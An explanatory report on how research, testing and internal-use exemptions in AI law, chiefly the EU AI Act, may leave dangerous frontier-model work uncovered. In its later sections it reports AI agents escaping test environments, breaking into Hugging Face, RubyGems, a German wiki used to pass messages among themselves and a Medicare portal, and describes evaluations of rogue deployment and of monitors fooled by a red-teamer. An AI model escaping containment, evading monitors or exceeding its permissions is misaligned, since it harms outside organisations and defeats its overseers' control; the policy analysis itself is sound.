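# Research, training and internal-use exemptions in AI law and the dangerous work they may leave uncovered

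## What the exemptions are and when a model becomes dangerous

Most AI laws exempt some work. A university may train a model without the paperwork a company would have to complete, and a company may build a system, test it and use it internally before any duty to assess its risks applies. These provisions are called exemptions, exceptions or exclusions. Legislators mostly wrote them for ordinary research, such as a doctoral student's experiment or a prototype on a bench. They may also cover dangerous capability work, which means building, drawing out, testing or using AI abilities that could cause mass harm: offensive hacking, help with biological weapons, or automated AI research.

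How much an exemption leaves uncovered depends on the law's trigger, which is the event that makes a legal duty apply, such as training a model, using it internally or releasing it. A law with an early trigger and a generous research exemption may cover the same work as a law with a late trigger and no exemption. Judging an exemption therefore requires knowing what happens to a model before its public release and when it becomes able to cause harm.

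### From plan to release

A model begins as a plan for how much computing power to buy, which data to collect and how large a system to build. The plan harms nobody, though a rival would want to steal the recipes in it. The planned amount of computation already matters under some US state laws, which define a frontier model as one that takes more than a set amount to train, usually 10^26 operations. This threshold is a less reliable marker than it looks. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, chief architect of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken less, including some that advanced the state of the art.

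The next stage is pre-training, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a predictor on a very large body of data. This produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the model, which can be stolen as soon as they exist. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters and train away any tendency to refuse requests.

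Post-training turns a model that only predicts text into one that can do useful work. It consists mainly of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the developer rewards success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills this teaches. Much of a model's dangerous ability comes from post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pre-training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), but on an index that Anthropic computes from many benchmarks, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5, as 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's charts. Anyone who inspected the two models after pre-training but not after post-training would have missed this difference.

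The developer next has to find out what the model can do. Evaluators have it try to break into practice networks or improve another model's training. They push hard because a test that fails to draw out an ability makes the model look safer than it is. The danger is an accident, because a hacking test requires the model to really try to break in. If the test environment isn't fully isolated, the model may attack a real target, as several companies found in 2026. Outside checks at this stage can be limited. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

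Companies often use a model themselves well before customers can. Internal deployment means making a model available for working use only inside the company that developed it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development because the system is already performing tasks and generating value. Some of those tasks are sensitive, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term "privileged tasks" for those that shape the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the systems that deploy them.

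Three harms become possible here: an employee could turn the model against outsiders, the model could misuse its permissions, and it could speed up the making of its successor. The last worries researchers most. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, summarizes the fear that once AI systems do much of the work of designing the next ones, capabilities could grow explosively and people might lose the ability to understand, audit or control the result.

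Release gives millions of outsiders access to a model, which greatly increases the risk of misuse. A developer that publishes a model's weights can also never take them back. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to regulate release. But even before a model is released, it can be stolen, tested carelessly, misused by insiders or used to automate research.

These stages also overlap. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo quotes, describes staff using snapshots of the model during late-stage training, with wider use over time. The model was therefore in development and in use at the same time, and several exemptions depend on distinguishing the two.

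### Five kinds of exemption

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research exemption | Frees work from a law because its purpose is scientific research | The EU AI Act leaves out models that someone builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development |
| Pre-market exemption | Frees research, testing and development until the product is sold, released or put to use | The same Act leaves out the testing of a model before its maker markets it or puts it into service |
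| Internal-use exemption | Leaves out models that only the organisation that built them uses | A US federal bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has enforcement only for systems that leave the company |
| Institutional exemption | Frees a kind of body, such as a university | New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, did not count accredited universities as large developers when they do academic research |
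| Data-use exception | Permits the use of data for research or training under copyright or privacy law | EU copyright law lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access, in order to mine them for scientific research |

In the EU clauses, "placing on the market" means first making a product available on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use by a deployer or for the provider's own use. The phrase "for the provider's own use" may bring some internal deployment under the Act. Pistillo treats this as an open question.

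An internal-use exemption seldom needs its own clause, because a law that applies only when a model is released exempts everything before release. For example, if a statute's only requirement is that developers publish a safety assessment before offering a model to the public, a company could train a model that finds flaws in banking software better than any human expert, use it for a year and never offer it to anyone. The company would have no duty under the statute, even though the text doesn't mention research or private use.

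This silent kind of exemption, which follows from a late trigger, is in one respect broader than the written kind because it has no conditions for a company to meet. A scientific research exemption does have conditions, for instance that research be the sole purpose, and a regulator can hold a company to them. Kwon and Casper found that under the federal bill in the table, a system that stays inside the company escapes enforcement whatever its capabilities or risks. However, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) all address risks from internal use.

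### Why legislators write them

Freedom of science is the oldest reason for exempting research. Under Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint", and a duty to seek permission before each experiment would be hard to reconcile with that. Some dangerous capability work is also safety research. People who study whether a model can deceive its overseers need a deceptive model to study, and a rule that didn't distinguish their work from other dangerous work would stop both. The argument for an exemption is strong for research that others can read and criticise, but much weaker for a secret model that writes a company's product code, even if the people using it are employed as researchers.

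A second reason comes from product safety law. A faulty kettle endangers the public once it is sold, so the law applies at the point of sale. Kwon and Casper trace the gaps in AI law to this approach, particularly its assumptions that development ends before deployment begins and that risk comes from use outside the company. Neither assumption holds for a model that a company uses internally while still changing it. Regulators in some other industries step in earlier. Kwon and Casper note that the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

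Most of the institutional exemptions exist because compliance is expensive. A large company can hire a compliance department, while a university group with four students and a grant cannot. Hardly any university can afford to train a frontier model, so exempting universities from rules on training seems to add little risk. Exempting their work on models whose weights anyone can download is riskier, because a small group can draw out a dangerous ability without training a model from scratch.

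Governments also fear falling behind other countries. A country that regulates training may lose laboratories or time to a rival that regulates only release. Rules on release carry a similar risk, so this fear can't by itself explain why laws regulate release but exempt earlier stages. Secrecy distinguishes those stages. Reports on unreleased models contain know-how that competitors want, and companies guard it closely. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

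### The strongest models are the ones inside

Companies can have a working model for months before they release it, and a law triggered by release does not cover that period. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public in 2023, and Pistillo finds signs of internal use before release for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and for GPT-5.5. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a Claude model with advanced hacking ability, for at least six weeks before announcing it.

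The newest figures come from the companies themselves. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pre-training loss of Anthropic's models, with three unreleased ones among them. 机器之心 gives the values, together with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Available to customers | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.243 | 177.4 |
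| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | No | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | No | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | No | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The September model already scored higher than Fable 5.2, which Anthropic didn't announce until November, so by that measure the public was about two months behind. The article also dates Fable 5.2 to September, and if Anthropic finished it then, that model too was inside the company for some weeks before the announcement. By November the gap between the internal and public models was 6.9 points, more than the 4.7 points between two successive public models, Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August. Kaplan also confirmed that the November model is the strongest one Anthropic has deployed internally, so people there are working with it. The index is Anthropic's own, but OpenAI's unreleased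 November model also outperformed its best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a loss of 0.732 on the company's code against 0.761.

A lead of two months means more when progress is fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss at OpenAI has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Capabilities have sped up far less. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

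Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including internal models on the chart shows that progress did more than jump once, with Mythos, and otherwise keep its old pace. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that it had. A legislator who judges the technology by what is on sale will underestimate both how capable it is and how quickly it is changing.

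### How an internal version differs

The model used inside a company may also need different handling from the public one, even when the two share weights. Developers train the version customers get to refuse harmful requests and surround it with content filters. Staff often work with what the industry calls a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. Kwon and Casper explain that companies accept this because they control the environment and know who the users are. This is a fair point, since it rules out anonymous criminals.

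An internal research system has far wider permissions than a public chatbot, which cannot run code on its maker's servers. The internal system may be able to read the company's private code, write to experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems with little human oversight. Employees may be able to rewrite its standing instructions, so one person with the right access could redirect it, either maliciously or through a badly written prompt.

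For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test of the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. A METR researcher spent some weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had covered the researcher's working notes, as they can cover a model's written reasoning. So the danger in early 2026 was limited, though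 METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Internal versions also lack outside users who notice faults. When a public model misbehaves, customers complain, academics write papers and journalists contact the company, regardless of what it discloses. An internal model draws no such reports, and it can change from week to week because no customer depends on a stable version. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or what companies use them for. The federal bill would let officials demand code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

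## The EU AI Act's research and pre-market exemptions

The EU AI Act has no clause on internal deployment, whereas California's SB 53 names it explicitly. Whether the Act covers a model that never leaves its developer depends on a few definitions, two exemptions and several recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Much of the argument here depends on the recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new scholarly commentary on these provisions to which Pistillo contributed, writes in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

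### What the Act applies to

Under *Article 2*, the EU AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU. It also applies to deployers (organisations and people that use an AI system) in the EU, and to providers and deployers elsewhere if someone in the EU uses the system's output. For general-purpose AI models, the article lists only one activity, placing them on the EU market.

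A model becomes a system when someone adds the parts that make it usable, such as an interface. The Act sets different duties for models and systems. Most of the heavy duties on systems apply to "high-risk" ones, such as those that help decide who gets a job or run critical infrastructure. A company's internal research agent is probably not one of these. The duties aimed at mass harm, above all the Article 55 duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, fall on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Reading the Act to cover an internal system but not the model inside it would therefore achieve little.

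### The scientific research exemption

Article 2(6) exempts from the Act any AI system or model, along with its output, that is "specifically developed and put into service" for "the sole purpose of scientific research ...". A general-purpose model that chemists use does not qualify, because its developer made it for many purposes. Recital 25 confirms that any AI system used in research, unless it was made solely for science, "should remain subject to the provisions of this Regulation". The exemption does not depend on who the developer is, so a company laboratory can claim it and a university can fall outside it.

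The Act doesn't define scientific research, though Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo takes two tests, the scale of the work and its purpose, from the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which makes a similar distinction. Under these tests, deliberately training models to misbehave in order to study the failure on a small scale would count as scientific research. So would the simulated fruit fly that Google DeepMind built with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to study how brain, body and surroundings produce behaviour. Work on making chips run more efficiently, or on training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems, would count as product-oriented. Most automated AI research inside a company would then fall outside the exemption.

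Neither test is reliable. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and a finding from pure research may end up in next year's model, as Pistillo concedes. Michèle Finck's article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025), which Pistillo cites, draws a parallel with the EU's data protection regulation. A recital in that law says scientific research should be interpreted broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. If a court applied this reading to the AI Act, a great deal of company research could count as scientific, and keeping the exemption narrow would depend almost entirely on the word "sole".

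### The pre-market exemption

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. It is easy to confuse with the scientific research exemption in Article 2(6), but Pistillo separates them by asking whether people are doing research on the model or with it. Article 2(8) applies while a laboratory trains a new model. If internal use counts as putting into service, Article 2(8) no longer applies once the laboratory uses the model to design its successor, and only Article 2(6) still could.

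It is also unclear how much of development Article 2(8) exempts. The safety organisation Apollo Research summarized an earlier version of this analysis in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). That version treated planning, pre-training and post-training as exempt. In the May 2026 version, Pistillo is more cautious and allows that the exemption may cover only some of these stages.

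The exemption explicitly does not cover testing "in real world conditions." *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) explains that this means trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A company that wants to do so must either follow Article 60, which requires a testing plan, or work in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled trial that an authority supervises. But Article 60 is a procedure for high-risk systems, so a developer who tests a general-purpose agent on live websites seems to lose the exemption without having any specific procedure to follow. This gap is relevant to the Commission's 2026 inquiries into agents that got out of their test environments.

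### The exclusion inside the definition

A third exclusion comes at the end of Article 3(63), which defines "general-purpose AI model". The definition excludes any model that a developer uses for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing it on the market. As a result, none of the duties on general-purpose models apply to such a model, however capable it is.

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act repeats this exclusion but adds a condition that the article lacks: research, development and prototyping must be the "sole purpose" of the use. Recital 109 is more generous than the articles because it would free people who "develop or use" models for scientific research from the duties on general-purpose models. Research use alone would be enough, whatever the model was built for. Pistillo answers that under EU case law a recital cannot depart from the articles, and Article 2(6) requires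 that the developer both made and deployed the model for science.

According to Wernick and Meding, the Commission did not examine the law's effect on academic research when it prepared its proposal, critics attacked early drafts for having no research exemption, and legislators added the present exemptions during the negotiations. A pre-final draft of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* already contains both exemptions, as paragraphs 5a and 5b (the draft has two paragraphs numbered 5a). The first covers "AI systems and models" in that draft, but "AI systems or AI models" in the final law. Pistillo raises the possibility that, because of the "or", it might be enough for either the model or the system around it to be purpose-built for science. A company could then wrap its ordinary model in a research tool and claim that the tool is exempt. The draft makes this reading less plausible, because the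 change from "and" to "or" looks like an editorial one.

### The case for covering internal deployment

Pistillo first argues that the Act applies to AI systems that companies use internally in the EU. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The Act does not define "supply", but in other EU product laws it means making available. No sale is needed, because a system can be put into service free of charge. The definition of an AI system also does not distinguish between systems for customers and systems for staff. So when a company lets employees in its Paris office use an internal coding agent, it has put that agent into service, and the Act applies.

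The Act could also apply in two other ways. The company's European branch, or employees in the Union who use the agent, could count as deployers. If the agent runs only in California but researchers in Paris use its results, the clause on output could apply.

Bringing models under the Act takes another step, because Article 2(1) covers them only when a provider places them on the market. Pistillo favours relying on Recital 97, which says a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. This happens almost automatically inside a company, because a bare model can do little until engineers connect it to code, computing power and other tools, which makes it part of a system. So by the time a model does real work for its developer, the law treats it as being on the market, and the duties on systemic risk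 apply.

On this reading, neither exemption gives the company much protection. The pre-market exemption ended when the company put the system into service. The scientific research exemption does not apply because designing the next commercial model is product-oriented work, or at least not purely scientific.

Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that "placing on the market" itself includes a company's own business use. The EU's deforestation regulation is a precedent of sorts, since acting in the course of a commercial activity there can include use in the trader's own business. This reading would leave hardly any difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, and Pistillo finds it the less persuasive of the two arguments.

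The argument from purpose is simpler. If the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models in them, it would regulate a company's weaker internal tools but not its strongest, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted. Pistillo notes, however, that some commentators see the duties on general-purpose models as a light version of those on systems, so legislators may have deliberately chosen a narrower trigger for models.

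### The contrary reading

The case against starts with Article 2(1), which covers both placing AI systems on the market and putting them into service, but covers only placing on the market for models. The natural inference is that putting a model into service triggers no duties. Article 3(63) supports this by excluding models in research and development. So does Recital 97, under which the duties "should in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

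That sentence comes directly after the one Pistillo relies on, and "in any case" makes it look like an exception. The contrary reading is surely right for an ordinary general-purpose model that sorts a company's expenses. It is harder to apply to a model that writes the code and generates the training data for the next public model. A regulator would say that this work is "essential for providing a product" because the product could not have existed in its present form without it. The company would say that its engineers could have built the product without the model, though more slowly.

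Under the next sentence of the recital, which matters most for frontier models, general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Because this sentence directly follows the passage on internal processes, it most naturally means that the passage does not exempt the most capable models. This is the best textual argument for covering them, and it is stronger than the argument from integration alone. An opponent can reply only that an obligation isn't "relevant" until something has triggered it, but that reading leaves the word "always" with little meaning.

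But three steps in Pistillo's argument are weak. The first is that it relies on a recital. Pistillo dismisses Recital 109 because a recital cannot depart from an article. A company's lawyers would use the same rule against Recital 97, since Article 2(1) brings models under the Act only when a provider places them on the market. Pistillo could answer that Recital 97 merely explains what "placing on the market" means, and EU courts do use recitals to interpret rules. This answer may well succeed, but it is a weak basis for duties that carry fines.

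The definition in Article 3(63) is a bigger difficulty because it excludes models "used for research" before they are placed on the market. In ordinary English, that describes a model that automates AI research, so the internal use that worries people most is also the one that fits the exclusion best. The sentence in Recital 25 that keeps research tools under the Act concerns systems and doesn't mention models. Pistillo could respond that the exclusion ends when the provider places the model on the market, and that building it into a working system already counts as doing so. Each side would then be assuming its own conclusion. The problem is clearest for a model the company never intends to release, because it is unclear whether the period "before" market placement continues indefinitely or never exists.

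The last weak point is geographic. The own use has to be "in the Union", and Pistillo admits that nobody knows how a court will interpret this. A US company could keep its newest model away from European staff until release. The clause on output would still cover a system whose results reach the EU, but it applies to systems, not models, so it triggers few of the important duties.

The Act probably covers a frontier model that employees in the EU use for everyday company work, but probably not one used only by researchers in California for their research. Most real cases fall somewhere between these two.

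### What the Commission and the legislators have added

The Commission published guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, after consulting on a working paper. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, compares the working paper with the final text. Pistillo points out that the guidelines include a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market. This helps the case for coverage considerably, because it means the Commission does not think market placement requires an outside customer. However, the example has to fit with Recital 97, so it presumably covers only internal processes on which a product or people's rights depend.

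A court could take a different view. The European Commission's official page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes the guidelines as not legally binding, though they reflect the Commission's interpretation and will guide enforcement. The guidelines have had practical weight since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models.

Legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not settle the matter. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed Article 2 in three places but left Articles 2(6), 2(8) and 3(63) unchanged. It lets providers use the Article 60 procedure for real-world testing of high-risk systems in more kinds of regulated product, and lets member states allow similar tests of machinery and other products that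 have their own safety laws. It also postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those in regulated products.

A new prohibition in the same law shows that legislators still prefer rules that apply only after development. It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the recitals, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images; it applies when someone markets, puts into service or uses such a system. This is sensible for image generators, since the harm comes from the pictures, but the approach works less well for an ability that can do harm during testing.

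The omnibus may matter more for who enforces the rules. It made the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of most systems in which one company built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The Office also supervises deployers of such systems, but only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group as the provider. A company using its own model internally fits that description, although the law doesn't mention the case. The Office can inspect premises in the Union, order access to a system and require the company to keep its records. If the Act covers internal systems, the Office can now examine them, at least where the company has premises in the Union.

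### The Code of Practice and the timing of reports

The voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Its safety and security chapter appears to go much further than the Act. Pistillo reports that signatories agree to assess and mitigate systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model reaches the market, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

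Signatories submit the detailed evidence later, in a Model Report due to the AI Office when they place the model on the market. The Code can't set an earlier starting point because it only explains duties that the Act creates. Signatories promise to assess risk throughout the model's lifecycle, but the AI Office therefore receives the details of earlier assessments only at release. If a company starts using a model internally in September and sells access to it in March, the AI Office learns in March which risks the company thought acceptable in September. If the company never sells access to the model, it may never submit a Model Report.

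A secret research model could still appear in the Model Report on its public successor, perhaps as a single line about tools, and an official who read that line would at least know what to ask about. Under the Code, a Model Report must describe how the provider has used the model it covers, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also give a high-level description of how the provider intends to develop that model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

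The due date of the Model Report, the most informative document in the EU's regime, depends on how one sentence of Recital 97 is read. If Pistillo is right that building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the report would be due when the company began using the model, and signatories would have to test internal models for their ability to automate research.

Companies that haven't signed could also argue that they owe no assessment during training, because Article 2(8) excludes development before release from the Act. The likely reply is that a provider must be able to show on release that it has dealt with the risks, which it can't do without having looked for them earlier. This would give companies a reason to test early, but it would not entitle a regulator to see the results before release. In explaining why the Commission no longer needs a formal act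 to approve such codes, the omnibus also notes that they have "limited legal effect" and that following one does not create a presumption of compliance.

### The complaint from universities

Wernick and Meding, who work at the University of Tübingen, argue that the exemption is too narrow, because researchers can lose it through ordinary publication. Article 2(6) covers systems that their makers put into service for science, which in practice means using them in-house or giving them directly to a collaborator, but it doesn't mention placing systems on the market. Machine learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models, and under the Act a product can be on the market even when it is free. A doctoral student who uploads a model to GitHub or Hugging Face, or puts a demonstration on a website, could therefore become a provider under the Act.

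The consequences could be serious. A provider of a high-risk system must document its design choices, data and security, and run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. For a researcher, that process would continue after publication. Companies and public bodies can both be fined up to €15 million for breaching the high-risk rules and up to €35 million for prohibited practices. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a 2026 position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, repeats the warning.

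Fewer researchers are exposed to the Act than these papers suggest. Making something available on the market requires a commercial activity. Under the Commission's guide to product rules, that is judged case by case, based on factors such as how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intention. Occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists don't count. Wernick and Meding respond that "commercial" has a broad meaning in the Act and covers professional work generally. They may be right, but a group that uploads one model with one paper still seems closer to a charity making an occasional supply than to a business. Open-source systems are exempt anyway under Article 2(12), unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to certain transparency rules. For general-purpose models, researchers can also cite Recital 109, although recitals are not binding.

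Article 2(6), the research exemption, excludes the systems it covers from the whole Act. Unlike the open-source exemption, it makes no exception for prohibited practices. Wernick and Meding therefore go too far in claiming that even in-house research on prohibited systems could create liability.

The rest of the complaint still matters, because a researcher who publishes a tool for a high-risk use, such as grading exams or screening migrants, has no clear protection. The exemptions also create a perverse incentive by giving the most secure protection to those who keep their models to themselves. A university group that publishes its work may lose its protection, while a company that trains a more dangerous model and tells nobody can stay inside the pre-market exemption for as long as it doesn't use the model.

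Wernick and Meding want the EU to amend the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation that confirms the freedom to publish. They suggest labelling research releases "pre-compliant research publications", with a safeguard to stop companies from using the label to avoid their duties. Until then, they advise researchers to publish bare models rather than systems, state that the model is solely for scientific research, and make anyone who downloads it agree to those terms. They admit that this advice doesn't suit general-purpose models well.

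### Biological models

AI models that specialise in biology, such as those that predict the structure of proteins or propose new genetic sequences, usually do not count as general-purpose because they lack the required "significant generality". Pistillo gives AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, as an example of a model that companies use internally but that is not general-purpose. The duties on systemic risk therefore do not apply to it, and the list of high-risk uses has no entry for designing proteins or viruses.

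Suppose a university group trains a model on viral genomes, and the model turns out to be good at suggesting changes that would help a virus spread. Article 2(6) exempts the model while it stays in the laboratory. If a drug company trains the same model to develop products, Article 2(6) does not apply, but Article 2(8) exempts the work until the company puts the model to use. After that the Act may apply, but it imposes hardly any duties. If the university group publishes the weights, it may lose the scientific research exemption, but again the Act imposes almost no duties.

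Wernick and Meding add that a research-only label should not protect a provider whose model poses obvious risks to health or safety. That caveat helps only if the provider already has a legal duty. Narrowing the research exemptions would therefore change little for biological models, which are left out mainly because they don't meet the definition of a general-purpose model and their uses are not on the high-risk list. But a language model that a company has trained further on genomes may keep enough general ability to meet that definition, and the systemic-risk duties could then apply once the company released it.

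## The 2026 break-outs from test environments and the EU exemption

Until the summer of 2026, the pre-market exemption in Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act interested mainly academic lawyers. Then, within about two months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The European Commission now has to decide whether the exemption still applies when a model being tested reaches another organisation's servers. No court has ruled on this, and as of early December the Commission had not opened a formal case.

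### Which models, and who knew

The most serious incident was an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. It lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). The agents broke in to get the answers to an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. They ran on two models whose legal positions differ. GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product available in Europe, as DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller technology firms, points out. The other is an internal research model that OpenAI never released and considers mainly responsible for the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

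Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken in. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents had also breached four other platforms, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026). Commission officials told Reuters OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public, as Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The European Parliament was evidently not told in advance. Brando Benifei, its lead negotiator on the Act, complained in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

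Two older OpenAI incidents came to light in September. In one, in May, OpenAI agents got into RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The registry stopped new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI says the agents used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. It also says it is still investigating how its agents behave during training, which suggests that the incident happened during development rather than a customer's use. Independent researchers, not OpenAI, made the case public. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that the company had filed no formal incident report on it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

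In the other incident, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Nobody has shown that they stole anything or did measurable damage. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report, but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI filed only after the story broke. Neither the company nor the Commission has said whether the models were on the market.

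Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that three Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a closed simulation, but a set-up error had given them live internet access. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), which gives these figures, does not say which of the three models Anthropic had already released, although the exemption may depend on whether a model had been released. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) brought the count to four.

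Meta confirmed a similar case in August (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the exercise.

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If the portal had been in an EU country, the AI Act would have required OpenAI to report the breach only if the model was already on the EU market, or if internal use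 counts as placing it on the market.

### From talks to a possible investigation

The Commission first responded publicly on 31 July, a day after Anthropic's announcement. Officials said they were in contact with both companies, expected more information from them and would consider following up "more formally". The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. On 7 September, the regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that the Commission had since sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies around the world, its first regulatory step under these rules. The Commission asked how providers secure their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break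 out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins. The requests are not accusations, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a long summary of the Euronews report, notes that the report mentions no finding against either company.

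Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. The Commission has officially confirmed only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies.

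### Is an escaped test model still exempt?

According to Bot Mutiny, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that legislators had never envisaged agents escaping during tests. Scannell thinks it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service just because the agent escaped.

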